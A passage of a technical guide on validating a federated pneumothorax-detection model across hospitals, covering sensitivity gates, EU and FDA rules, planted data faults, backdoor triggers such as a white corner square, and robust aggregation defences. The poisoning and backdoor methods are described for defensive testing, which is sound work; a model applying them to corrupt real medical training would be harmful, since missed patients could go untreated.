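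Scores fell mostly on the medical-device data, where the federated model found only 29.0% of abnormal records. About 95% of the test records from these devices were abnormal, compared with 47% for the others. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues suggest that averaging models from such different sites lowered the scores, although they did not test this by varying the share of abnormal records.

The result also depended heavily on when training stopped. The federated model found 98.0% of abnormal records after round 12, 37.3% after round 19 and 53.0% after round 20, the last round. For the medical devices, it found only 0.3% after round 19. A team that chose the round after seeing the test results could have reported almost any of these numbers. The plan should therefore fix the number of rounds or include a rule for choosing it using data outside the test set.

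Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns scores into more realistic probabilities without changing the records' ranking. Sensitivity for the medical devices rose from 29.0% to 99.0%, and 96.1% of the flagged records were truly abnormal. They conclude that a significant part of the loss came from poor calibration, not from a reduced ability to tell records apart.

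This repair is less impressive than it looks. Because 95.1% of these records were abnormal, a program that flagged every record would find all the abnormal ones, and 95.1% of its flags would be correct. In the paper, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of normal records left unflagged) fell from 0.645 to 0.607. Given its sensitivity of 0.990, the recalibrated model must have raised false alarms on about 78% of normal medical-device records. A hospital that checked only sensitivity would have missed these false alarms.

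The study has other weaknesses. The model's inputs include the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which nearly reveals the answer and may explain the very high AUCs. The paper also lists 113 records for one site in one table and 3,049 test records for the same site in another. Its numbers are a poor basis for predicting how a hospital model will behave. But AUC is insensitive to a shift in scores by definition, so that point doesn't depend on this study.

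For the pneumothorax model, the plan should require each hospital's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold the hospitals will use. AUC is still useful for finding the cause of a failure. If sensitivity falls but AUC stays high, the team should check the threshold and calibration first. If both fall, the model has probably become worse at recognising the disease.

### Setting the pass marks

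Pass marks should be based on how much harm clinicians are willing to accept, not on what the current model achieves. Suppose the radiologists in the example decide that the model must find at least 90% of pneumothoraces overall and at least 85% at every hospital. The team can work out how often these marks would lead to the wrong decision. With 200 test cases per hospital, a model that truly finds 92% everywhere will almost always pass. A model that truly finds only 80% at one hospital will still reach 85% there by luck about one time in twenty. If the radiologists consider that too risky, the test needs more cases or a higher pass mark.

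Attack success rates need a baseline, because even a clean model misses some cases. If a clean model misses 10% of pneumothoraces when the X-rays carry a small mark, and an attacked model misses 12%, the attack has added two percentage points. The gate should limit this increase.

The following plan for the ten hospitals would fit on a page. Its figures are illustrative, and the hospitals' clinicians would have to agree on the real ones.

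| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flagged X-rays move to the top of the reading list, and a radiologist reads every X-ray |
| Worst harm | A patient with a large pneumothorax waits longer because the model missed it |
| Faulty hospitals | Up to three at once, through a shared export program |
| Hostile hospitals | One, with a copy of the model and control of its own records and updates |
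| Outside attacker | Can alter single X-rays and see whether the model flags them |
| Left out | Hostile coordinator, hospitals working together, theft of patient data |
| Measures | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at each hospital, at a fixed threshold |
| Repeats | Five training runs with different seeds for every simulated test |

| Phase | What the team does | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean simulation | Divides public X-rays among ten simulated hospitals and trains without faults | Averaged over five runs, sensitivity of at least 90% overall and 85% at each hospital, with false alarms on at most 5% of other X-rays |
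| 2. Planted faults | Swaps labels at three sites, inflates one site's record count, and sends hostile updates from one site | Sensitivity at each unaffected site falls by at most 3 points, and a planted trigger adds at most 5 points to the share missed |
| 3. Real training | Trains the actual model across the hospitals, while outside radiologists check a sample of each hospital's test labels | The same marks as in phase 1, for the single model that the hospitals intend to use |
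| 4. Rare cases | Tests real and synthetic images of unusual pneumothoraces | The model finds at least 80% of the real ones, whatever it scores on the synthetic ones |
| 5. Altered X-rays | Attacks the finished model with small changes to its inputs | Sensitivity of at least 80% against the outside attacker, and the software rejects files that changed after leaving the scanner |
| 6. Overload | Sends twice the traffic of the busiest hour and cuts connections | The model scores 99% of X-rays within one minute, and unscored X-rays keep their normal place in the list |
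| 7. Silent trial | Runs the model on live X-rays at all ten hospitals for three months and hides the output | Sensitivity of at least 90% overall and 80% at each hospital |
| 8. Local pilot | Lets one hospital use the flags under supervision for three months | No serious harm traced to the model, and radiologists read X-rays with pneumothorax sooner than before |

Some gates depend on how many cases the team can collect. In three months, the ten hospitals would take about 50,000 X-rays, of which about 1,000 would show a pneumothorax, or only about 100 per hospital. The pass mark for each hospital is therefore lower in the silent trial than in the earlier phases. The team has to calculate separately how many images it needs for the unusual forms in phase 4. The pilot also needs its own rules for stopping early.

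Earlier phases generally need fewer resources than later ones, and the model cannot affect a patient's care until the pilot. If the model fails a gate, the team fixes the cause and repeats every earlier phase that the change could affect. For example, if the team changes the threshold, it must measure sensitivity and false alarms again everywhere, but it doesn't need to repeat the overload test.

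The team also needs fresh test images after several failed attempts, because developers gradually adjust the model to suit images they reuse. Even with fresh images, a bad model with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Somebody outside the development team should hold the test images back and decide whether the model has passed.

### What regulators ask for

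The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Manufacturers will have to state the model's accuracy in its instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The planted data errors and the overload test in the example plan correspond to this requirement. Manufacturers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort its later training.

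The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figures, and it doesn't explicitly require results from each hospital. A manufacturer that reports only an average may therefore meet the wording while telling a hospital little about its own patients, so hospitals should ask for the model's performance at its worst site.

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved its start date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It removed machinery, but not medical devices, from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly.

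A device on the market before August 2028 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The hospitals in the example would need legal advice on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change and whether the exception covers public hospitals.

The rules may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical-device rules the main framework for such products. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee also wants to remove requirements that appear in both sets of rules. Both positions are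 still in the legislative process. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act and product-safety laws fit together.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. It covers what manufacturers should submit about an AI-enabled device and how they should manage the device after release. Its cybersecurity section includes data poisoning and inputs designed to evade the model. The FDA may revise these recommendations, so manufacturers should check for a newer version before preparing a submission.

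The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, is also relevant to federations that want to keep training after release. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For the pneumothorax model, the plan could specify which gates each retrained version must pass before the hospitals use it.

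## Planting faulty and malicious data in a simulated federation

In phase 2 of the example plan, the test team builds a copy of the federation, damages one site's data or updates on purpose, and measures how much worse the model becomes at every site. The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the federation's software into an isolated environment and give each simulated hospital public data.
2. Train clean baseline models with several seeds.
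3. Plant one fault at a time.
4. Vary the size and timing of the fault.
5. Compare each damaged model with the clean model that has the same seed.
6. Destroy the corrupted models.

### Copying the federation

The simulated federation should run the same code as the real one, with the same preprocessing, combining rule and number of rounds. Even small simplifications can change the result. For example, if only the simulation rescales each hospital's data separately, it could hide a unit error that would do harm in the real federation.

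The copy also needs its own machines or accounts, with no passwords for the real coordinator and no way to send files out. Otherwise, one mistyped address could send a damaged model to the real federation.

Patient records have to stay in the hospitals, so the team works with public X-rays. In many public collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. According to *A Review of Recent Advances in Deep Learning Models*, which covers chest radiography, such labels contain errors, partly because reports leave out some abnormalities. A "clean" baseline therefore has no planted faults but may still contain wrong labels.

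*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* points out that wrong labels distort evaluation as well as training, so the test images need accurate labels. Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays with a rare condition and 9,900 without it, and 1% of the 9,900 are wrongly labeled as having the condition. The set then appears to have 199 positives, and a perfect model would seem to find only about half of them. Radiologists should check the test labels before the team trains any models.

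### Why artificial hospitals can mislead

Many public datasets don't record which hospital an image came from, so researchers divide the images among simulated hospitals. The usual method draws each site's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A lower value of the parameter α makes the shares more uneven. With ten sites and α = 10, a site's share of the pneumothorax cases, for example, averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With α = 0.5, the standard deviation is 12 points, so some sites get almost no cases and others get a third of them. *FHBench* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning in health care, uses this method for the image collection MedMNIST, which has no built-in sites.

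The method changes how many cases a site has but not what the cases look like. *Federated Semi-Supervised Graph Neural Networks with Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) divides a dataset on diabetes in pregnancy among three artificial hospitals with α = 0.5, which gives them diabetes rates of about 28%, 41% and 38%. The women with diabetes at all three sites are still random draws from one pool, with the same laboratory methods and diagnostic rules, so the paper overstates the difference when it claims that each site has "a legitimately different patient population".

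Real hospitals differ in several ways at once. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of data differences in federated learning, lists features that artificial splits lack, including very uneven site sizes, missing classes, and traces of local equipment and workflow. One of these features appeared in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, a project on heart CT scans at eight German university hospitals, where no single set of labels existed at every hospital.

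Simulated hospitals probably make a federation look safer than it is. If nine honest sites have very similar X-rays, their updates agree, which limits the effect of a bad update from the tenth site and makes it easy to spot. Real differences between hospitals weaken both protections. However, a very uneven artificial split of the data can harm the model so much, even without a planted fault, that adding one makes little difference and the fault seems mild.

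The review recommends using real site boundaries wherever possible and adding an artificial split, with its α reported, for controlled comparisons. *FLamby* (2022) collects seven medical datasets with real boundaries. If a team can only find public X-rays from four institutions, it can divide the larger collections to get ten sites, but it should never mix images from two institutions at one site. For image data without boundaries, *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney-stone recognition, suggests combining uneven splits with image artefacts and noise. This is better than varying only the class counts, although the team still has to guess which artefacts a real hospital's images would have.

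### A catalogue of faults

The following faults are simple enough to plant in a few lines of code, and each imitates something that could happen at a hospital.

| Fault | What the team does at one site | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Exchanges "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" for all images from one scanner | An export script that reads a code the wrong way round |
| Wrong units | Multiplies blood glucose readings by 18, or stores pixel values on a scale of 0 to 4,095 when the other sites use 0 to 255 | A laboratory or scanner with different export settings |
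| Inverted images | Turns black into white and white into black | Software that ignores the file's setting for which pixel values are dark |
| Duplicates | Includes the same examinations three times | A repeated export, or several processed copies of one image |
| Outdated preprocessing | Crops and resizes images with the previous version of the software | A hospital that missed an update |
| Wrong record count | Reports 100,000 records when it has 10,000 | A typing error, or a count of files instead of examinations |
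| Flipped labels | Changes "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax" but leaves the other labels alone | An insider who can edit records and wants the model to miss patients |
| Visible trigger | Puts a plain white square in the corner of some X-rays with pneumothorax and labels them "no pneumothorax" | An insider who plants a backdoor |
| Oversized update | Multiplies the site's update by ten before sending it | An insider who controls the training software |

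Label errors also arise without an export script. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, a study of physiological signals, lists four sources of these errors: too little information, labelling by non-experts, subjective judgement and data-encoding problems. Subjective errors may be random, as when annotators are tired, or concentrated in one class, as when annotators misunderstand its definition.

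The two patterns do very different damage. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays might have 200 that show pneumothorax. If 100 random labels are wrong, only about two of them belong to patients with pneumothorax. If all 100 errors are missed pneumothoraces, the hospital has mislabelled half its pneumothorax cases. The share of wrong labels is 1% either way, so a test report should give the error rate for each class.

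Some labels will conflict even before the team plants any bad data. *Collaborative training of medical artificial intelligence models with non-uniform labels*, which used more than 680,000 chest X-rays from five hospitals, describes incompatible labelling as the norm.

Duplicates need particular care because they can raise a site's score. If copies of one X-ray end up in both the training and test images, the model is tested on an image it was trained on. The team should set aside the test patients first, then duplicate only training records. In a second experiment, it can duplicate records before the split to measure how much this mistake inflates the score.

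The team should plant data faults in the raw files so that they pass through the whole preprocessing chain. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, found that most attack code instead adds the trigger after the software has rescaled the image, although a real trigger would already be in the image when it arrives. In the code for one attack, the altered images could contain pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. Before a long training run, somebody should open a few damaged images and count the changed labels.

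### Clean baselines and matched comparisons

The team should train the clean and damaged models with the same five seeds. The figures in this invented example are the sensitivity at one hospital with sound data, before and after the team swaps labels at other hospitals.

| Seed | Clean model | Damaged model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 87% | 4 points |
| 2 | 89% | 86% | 3 points |
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
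| 4 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 4 points |

The average drop is 4 points, more than the 3 points the plan allows, so the model fails. A team that trained each model once could have compared the clean model from seed 5 with the damaged model from seed 3 and found no drop. With the seeds swapped, it would have found a drop of 8 points.

Matching works because both models are then trained with the same random choices. It works less well for faults that change the number of records, such as duplicates, because they also change the order of the images.

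A clean model's scores can also change from round to round. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, three real sites trained a model for 50 rounds with no planted faults, and additional rounds improved it at some sites and made it worse at others. A falling score at one hospital is therefore not enough to show that a fault caused the drop, so the team should compare clean and damaged models after the same number of rounds.

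### How accuracy hides missed patients

Suppose the test set has 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a rare condition. The clean model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. After the team plants a fault, the model finds only 30, with the same number of false alarms.

| | Clean model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found | 90 | 30 |
| Patients missed | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
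| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.35% |

The model misses 60 more patients, but its accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points, because 60 images are 0.6% of 10,000.

Accuracy can even rise, because a fault that makes the model miss patients often makes it less likely to flag anyone, which also reduces false alarms. If false alarms fell from 495 to 396, that drop of 99 would exceed the 60 additional missed patients, and the damaged model's accuracy would be 95.34%, higher than the clean model's.

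A hundred positive cases are enough to detect a 60-point drop but too few to test the plan's 3-point limit, which would be a difference of three patients. With 1,000 positive cases, it would be 30 patients. A public test set that large may not exist for a condition this rare, in which case the team has to report that it could rule out only larger drops.

### Varying size and timing

To find out how much bad data the model can tolerate, the team might swap 5%, then 20%, then all of one site's labels, and repeat the test with three sites at once. *Contrastive prototype federated learning against noisy labels in fetal standard plane detection* similarly tested FedAvg on ultrasound images with 0%, 20% and 50% wrong labels. It reported separate scores for Spain and five African countries, so that an average would not mask a drop in performance in one country.

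Tanvir, Rabby and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems*, varied the share of hostile sites. The accuracy of their strongest baseline model fell at every step:

| Hostile sites | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.888 |
| 20% | 0.853 |
| 30% | 0.814 |

The share of wrong answers rose from 7.2% to 18.6%. But the model detects cyberattacks in the network traffic of medical devices and in electronic records, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how many patients a damaged X-ray model would miss.

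The design also differs from a persistent fault at one hospital, because the simulation picked new hostile sites in every round. These sites sent random noise or reversed updates. With 30% of sites hostile, any given site sent normal updates in about 70% of rounds, whereas a hospital with a broken export script sends bad updates in every round.

It is also unclear how the baselines were tested. The poisoning test includes random forests, which consist of decision trees and have no gradient updates to reverse, but leaves out the FedAvg baseline used elsewhere in the paper. The paper reports 95.3% accuracy for its own method in one table and 98.7% or 99.6% in another, apparently on the same combined data. The steady decline is plausible, but these figures are a poor basis for setting a pass mark.

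Poisoning more sites does not always make an attack more successful. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on images, text and tables under conditions meant to resemble real use. Attack success often rose and fell irregularly as the share of poisoned sites increased. On a dataset of purchases, one attack succeeded often at only one share of poisoned sites, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed.

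Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised simulations overstate the danger, but their main reasons apply better to phones than to hospitals. They simulate 100 devices and pick ten at random for each round, so a hostile device takes part in only one round in ten on average. In a survey of 50 papers on defences, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (*Decoding FL Defenses*, 2025) note that hospitals usually all train in every round.

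Chen and colleagues give advice on measurement that is useful for hospitals too. They average the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, rather than relying on the last round, and report how much it varies, along with the ordinary accuracy. For a federation that trains for 50 rounds, this means averaging over the last five. The team should also report the score of the exact model that the hospitals would keep, because that is the model patients will get.

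If a fault affects only the first ten rounds of a 50-round training run, the model may recover during the 40 clean rounds that follow, but a fault in the last round leaves no time for recovery. In the multiple sclerosis federation, the system kept only the parameters from the last round, so any damage in that round would have remained in the finished model. The team should test a fault that lasts throughout training and one that begins shortly before the end.

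Testing nine faults at three sizes and two start times, with five seeds each, takes 270 training runs, plus five clean ones. At two hours per run, one machine would need about 23 days. A shorter plan starts with only the largest size of each fault, present throughout training, which takes 45 damaged runs. The team then studies the harmful faults in more detail and tries at least one smaller size of the others, because the largest size doesn't always do the most harm.

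The team should first test each fault alone so that it can tell which fault caused the damage. It should then test pairs that could plausibly occur together, such as swapped labels and an inflated record count.

The team should also record whether the hospitals would have noticed the fault. FeTS, the brain-tumour federation with 71 sites, had real labelling errors. According to *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, the project could detect and correct such errors during training only if they strongly affected the overall validation score. It found subtler errors after training by looking for sites where the shared model scored unusually low. One such site, Site 48, had wrong labels that did not seem to harm the shared model.

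This check worked because the other 70 sites outweighed Site 48, so the model did not learn Site 48's errors and scored badly against its labels. In a federation of ten sites, or if the faulty site had a large share of the weight, the model might learn the errors and score well on test labels that are wrong in the same way. Researchers can use a simulation to find how large a faulty site has to be before its low score disappears.

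### What BackFed standardises

Studies of backdoors are hard to compare because they differ in the number of attackers, how they divide the data and how they define success. BackFed provides common code for 14 attacks and 17 defences. In its main experiments, an attacker controls 10% of the participants and poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack starts after the model's normal training and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 clean rounds.

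For each attack, Dao and colleagues report the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest rate in any round. They also report the attack's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack in which the success rate stays above 50%.

With plain FedAvg, a simple fixed mark used as a trigger caused the intended error on 58.2% of small photographs and 65.2% of handwritten characters. The trigger's lifespan was 263 rounds for the photographs but only 48 for the characters. Because lifespan can vary this much between kinds of data, a hospital should not rely on a recovery time measured on a different task.

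Some published attacks were weaker than claimed. One did much worse when the coordinator picked attackers at random, and recovered when Dao and colleagues restored the original paper's pattern of participation. A later version of *BackFed* reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their results, and that most attacks need so much computing time that a coordinator could stop them with a deadline. But a deadline has to be generous if hospitals have slow computers, and it doesn't stop attacks that just add a simple mark to the records beforehand.

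The benchmark also shows why the trigger test should be run on a clean model. For one type of trigger, the attack success rate on photographs was as high as 60% before any poisoning. Someone who tested only the poisoned model would have wrongly attributed this weakness to the poisoned training.

BackFed has no medical data, and two of its design choices make it a poor substitute for a hospital's own simulation. First, it selects participants at random, so with ten attackers among 100 participants and ten places per round, about a third of rounds include no attacker. Second, its version of FedAvg gives every site the same weight, to stop attackers from exaggerating their record counts. This sensible precaution also means that the wrong-record-count fault would have no effect. A federation that weights sites by their records has to test that fault with its own combining rule.

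BackFed covers only backdoors. *SoK* (2025) describes a broader benchmark with more than 32 attacks and defences, including attacks on both the training data and the updates. Teams will still have to plant accidental faults, such as wrong units, themselves. They should also choose a realistic task. Khan and colleagues found that around 30% of the defence papers they surveyed tested only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison.

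### Does the damage last after the bad site leaves?

After a faulty hospital is removed from the federation, the model still retains what it learned from that hospital. To find out how long the damage lasts, the team saves the damaged model, stops the fault and continues training, testing the model after every round.

There are two cases to test, one where the tenth hospital repairs its data and stays, and one where it leaves and takes its good records with it. Each case needs its own comparison model, which starts from the clean baseline and trains for the same number of extra rounds with the same hospitals. Otherwise, when the hospital leaves, the team might mistake the effect of losing its patients' data for lasting damage from the fault.

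Recovery from a labelling fault might be gradual. If each clean round removed a tenth of the remaining damage, a drop of 30 points would shrink to 3 points after 22 rounds. Those rounds may take a day in a simulation but would take almost two years in a federation that trains one round a month. The test report should therefore convert rounds into calendar time.

A backdoor may fade more slowly, so the team has to keep testing the model on images that contain the trigger, even after its ordinary scores return to normal.

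BackFed's lifespan is a useful measure of persistence, but its 50% threshold is too lenient for a medical model. One attack on photographs never exceeded a 46.1% success rate, so its lifespan was zero, although it caused the intended error on more than a third of the targeted images at the end of the attack. For the pneumothorax model, the team could instead count the rounds until the trigger adds no more than 5 points to the share of missed patients, which is the plan's limit.

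The test also has to last long enough to show when a backdoor fades. Two other attacks on photographs had lifespans of 299 rounds, practically the whole observation period, so the experiment can't show how much longer they would have lasted. A team with such a result should report "more than 299 rounds" and not assume the model recovers soon afterwards.

Recovery also depends on how much of the combined update the coordinator applies in each round, a setting called the server learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a backdoor take hold faster but also fade faster once the attack stopped. The simulation should use the real federation's rate, and the team should repeat the persistence test if the hospitals later change that rate.

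If the damage lasts too long, the hospitals need another way to recover, such as going back to a model saved before the fault began. The team can rehearse this in the simulation by restoring the saved model, training it without the faulty data and checking whether it matches the clean comparison. This only works if the hospitals keep enough old versions. If nobody notices a fault for 30 rounds, they need a copy from more than 30 rounds ago.

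### Destroying the corrupted models

If a corrupted model stays on a shared drive, a colleague might mistake it for a good one and start real training from it. The team should mark corrupted models clearly from the beginning and delete them once someone outside the team has checked the results.

Cleanup must delete the final model, the intermediate versions that training software saves, and the updates from the faulty site, which can recreate part of the damage. It must also delete the altered images and labels, along with any backups of these files.

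The team should keep the scores, the software versions, the seeds and a description of each fault so it can repeat the test after the model changes. It should also keep a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the file) of every corrupted model. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, but the hospitals can compare it with the hash of any model they are about to install and reject an exact copy that was missed during deletion.

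## Testing the defences that limit a bad site's influence

After measuring the damage from one bad hospital, a team can repeat the runs with the same seeds and faults using robust aggregation, which combines the hospitals' updates under a rule that limits extreme ones. Each such rule relies on an assumption about what a bad update looks like, and updates from an honest hospital with unusual patients may also fit that description.

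### One parameter under four rules

Suppose the ten hospitals are equally large and each sends an update for one parameter of the pneumothorax model. Eight ordinary hospitals send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A hostile hospital sends −9. The tenth, a specialist lung centre that treats many unusual forms of pneumothorax, sends an honest update of +3.

FedAvg takes the mean:

(8 − 9 + 3) / 10 = 0.2

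The mean of the nine honest hospitals is 11/9, or about 1.22, so the hostile one has cancelled most of the step.

In clipping, the coordinator scales any update longer than a fixed limit down to that limit before averaging. An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. For a single parameter, this is the size of the change, ignoring its sign. With a limit of 2, the −9 becomes −2 and the +3 becomes +2, so the mean is (8 − 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8.

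The coordinate-wise median sorts the hospitals' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of hospitals is even. Here the fifth and sixth values are both 1.0, so the median is 1.0.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but it drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes both the attacker's −9 and the specialist's +3, and the remaining eight values average 1.0.

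The last column of this table shows what happens if the hostile hospital is honest after all and sends +1.

| Rule | One hospital sends −9 | The same hospital sends +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.04 |

Under attack, the median and the trimmed mean come closest to the average across the honest sites. However, they lose most of the lung centre's contribution when there is no attack, and only FedAvg keeps all of it.

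### What each rule assumes

Clipping is designed to counter harmful updates that are large. With a limit of 2 and ten equally weighted hospitals, no site can shift the average update by more than 0.2. This works well against large accidental errors. In the earlier example of mixed-up glucose units, a limit of 5 would change the average update from about −70 to +1.75. Clipping does little against swapped labels, because the resulting update can be a normal size.

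The median depends on more than half of the hospitals being sound and sending similar values. Suppose three of the ten have swapped their labels, and the model already gives clear pneumothoraces a probability of 0.9. The seven sound hospitals push the score by +0.1 and the other three by −0.9. The mean is −0.2, so FedAvg makes the model worse, while the median is +0.1 and the model keeps learning. In its usual form, the median also ignores record counts, so a wrong count does no harm, but a hospital with 100,000 records has no more influence than one with 10,000.

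The trimmed mean works only if the number of hospitals sending bad values in the same direction is no greater than the number of values dropped from each end. Alruwaili and Moulahi write in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (2026) that dropping a fraction β of the values from each end protects against a hostile share of up to 2β. This is not true if the attackers all send values that are wrong in the same direction. If a second hospital sends −9 instead of 1.0, dropping one value from each end leaves one −9 in the average, which becomes −0.25. To withstand three hospitals with the same faulty export program, the rule has to drop three values from each end, or six of the ten.

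Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The team first chooses f, the number of bad sites it wants to withstand. For each of the n updates, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. It then uses the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

With ten hospitals and f = 1, Krum uses the seven nearest neighbours. In the one-parameter example, the total squared distance is 0.28 for a hospital that sent 1.0, about 27 for the lung centre and about 694 for the attacker. Krum picks one of the two hospitals that sent 1.0 and uses only that hospital's update for the new global model. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, so it discards fewer of them.

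Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires at least 2f + 3 sites, where f is the number of bad ones. Three bad sites require nine in total and four require eleven, so a network of ten hospitals can withstand at most three. With four bad sites among the ten, Krum would score each update against only four neighbours, all of which could be bad. The guarantee also assumes that honest updates scatter randomly around one common value, which is not the case when a lung centre joins a group of general hospitals.

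### When the unusual hospital is honest

The median can remove a specialist's influence entirely. For example, a parameter might react only to one unusual form of pneumothorax. If four of ten hospitals have such X-rays and send an update of +1, while the other six have none and send 0, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0. The model then never learns the form, however long training lasts.

A backdoor produces the same pattern as the rare disease, so these numbers can't be used to tell them apart. The poisoned hospital sends a large update for the parameter that responds to the trigger, and the others send nearly zero. The median blocks the backdoor because too few hospitals send large updates, and it ignores the rare disease for the same reason.

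In large networks, many parameters serve several purposes, so the loss should be less complete, but it still appears in experiments. Badidi and Elharrouss, in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, trained simple models across 100 simulated sites with uneven data. With no attack, models aggregated with FedAvg predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text with 27.4% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the median.

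The medical evidence on this point is weaker. *FedAgain*, which proposes a defence for kidney-stone recognition, tested simulated hospitals that each specialised in two types of stone, with 30% of the sites corrupted. Average accuracy was 73.98% with median aggregation and 75.31% with FedAvg, a small gap compared with the spread across the datasets. The paper also reports the same two figures for an experiment with 10% corrupted sites and evenly mixed data, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

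If a rule rejects a hospital's update, the coordinator can hold it back and ask staff there to check their labels, units and record counts, an option that a network of millions of phones lacks. If they find no fault, the coordinator can include the update in the next round. This check would clear the lung centre's update and catch many accidental errors, although an insider could still lie.

### Scoring updates on trusted data

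Some defences check each update against data that the coordinator trusts. In FLTrust, the coordinator trains the model on a small dataset of its own to get a reference update. It then weights each hospital's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FLTrust replaces negative values with zero.

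Suppose the model has two parameters and the reference update is (1, 1). An ordinary hospital that also sends (1, 1) gets a weight of 1, and a hostile one that sends (−9, −9) gets 0. If the lung centre sends (3, −1), its similarity is

(3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.45

The lung centre keeps less than half the weight of an ordinary hospital.

The method assumes that the trusted data represents every hospital's patients. If the coordinator holds 1,000 public X-rays and an unusual form of a disease appears in one X-ray in 10,000, the set has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Without an example, the reference update trained on the set can't reflect that form.

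A more direct test checks whether the model scores better with a site's update than without it. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) does this with Shapley values. A site's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model's score when that site joins different groups of other sites. In one run, four of ten sites multiplied their updates by 20. One of the four had a Shapley value of zero in every round, but another had the highest value of all ten sites throughout, because its data resembled the test data closely enough to keep its value high despite the tampering.

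*Don't Reach for the Stars* (Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) moves the scoring to the hospitals and removes the coordinator. Each hospital receives the others' updates, tests them on its own validation records and combines only those that agree with its own model. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay argue that the distance between two models' parameters is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. They simulated sites that sent noisy, reversed or randomly initialised models, and report that their method beat central and other decentralised methods on two datasets.

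This design gives every hospital a different model, so a test team would have to test ten models for the ten hospitals. Also, if a hospital's validation records have swapped labels, it will favour updates that contain the same error.

### Trust built up over rounds

A coordinator can also keep a record of how each site has behaved. In Badidi and Elharrouss's system, every site has a trust score between 0 and 1. After each round, the coordinator updates it:

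new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × this round's score

If a hospital with a trust of 0.9 starts to score 0.3, its trust falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then about 0.38. This gradual decline keeps a good hospital from losing all its trust after one bad round, but it also lets a hospital that turns bad keep some trust for several rounds. The system therefore also checks each site's update in the current round, and can immediately cut the site's weight to a tenth if the update points away from the median.

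Each round's score is weighted 65% on agreement with the median update, 20% on steadiness of the update's length, and 15% on similarity of the site's label mix to that of the whole federation. The last part penalises specialist sites directly. If 30% of the lung centre's X-rays show pneumothorax, compared with 2% across the federation, the formula lowers the centre's trust by about 0.05.

With 30% of sites hostile, the system gave honest sites an average final trust of 0.64 and hostile sites 0.54 on a task with small photographs. On the Shakespeare text, the figures were 0.62 and 0.56. The penalty for having unusual patients, though small in absolute terms, would be about half of the first gap and most of the second.

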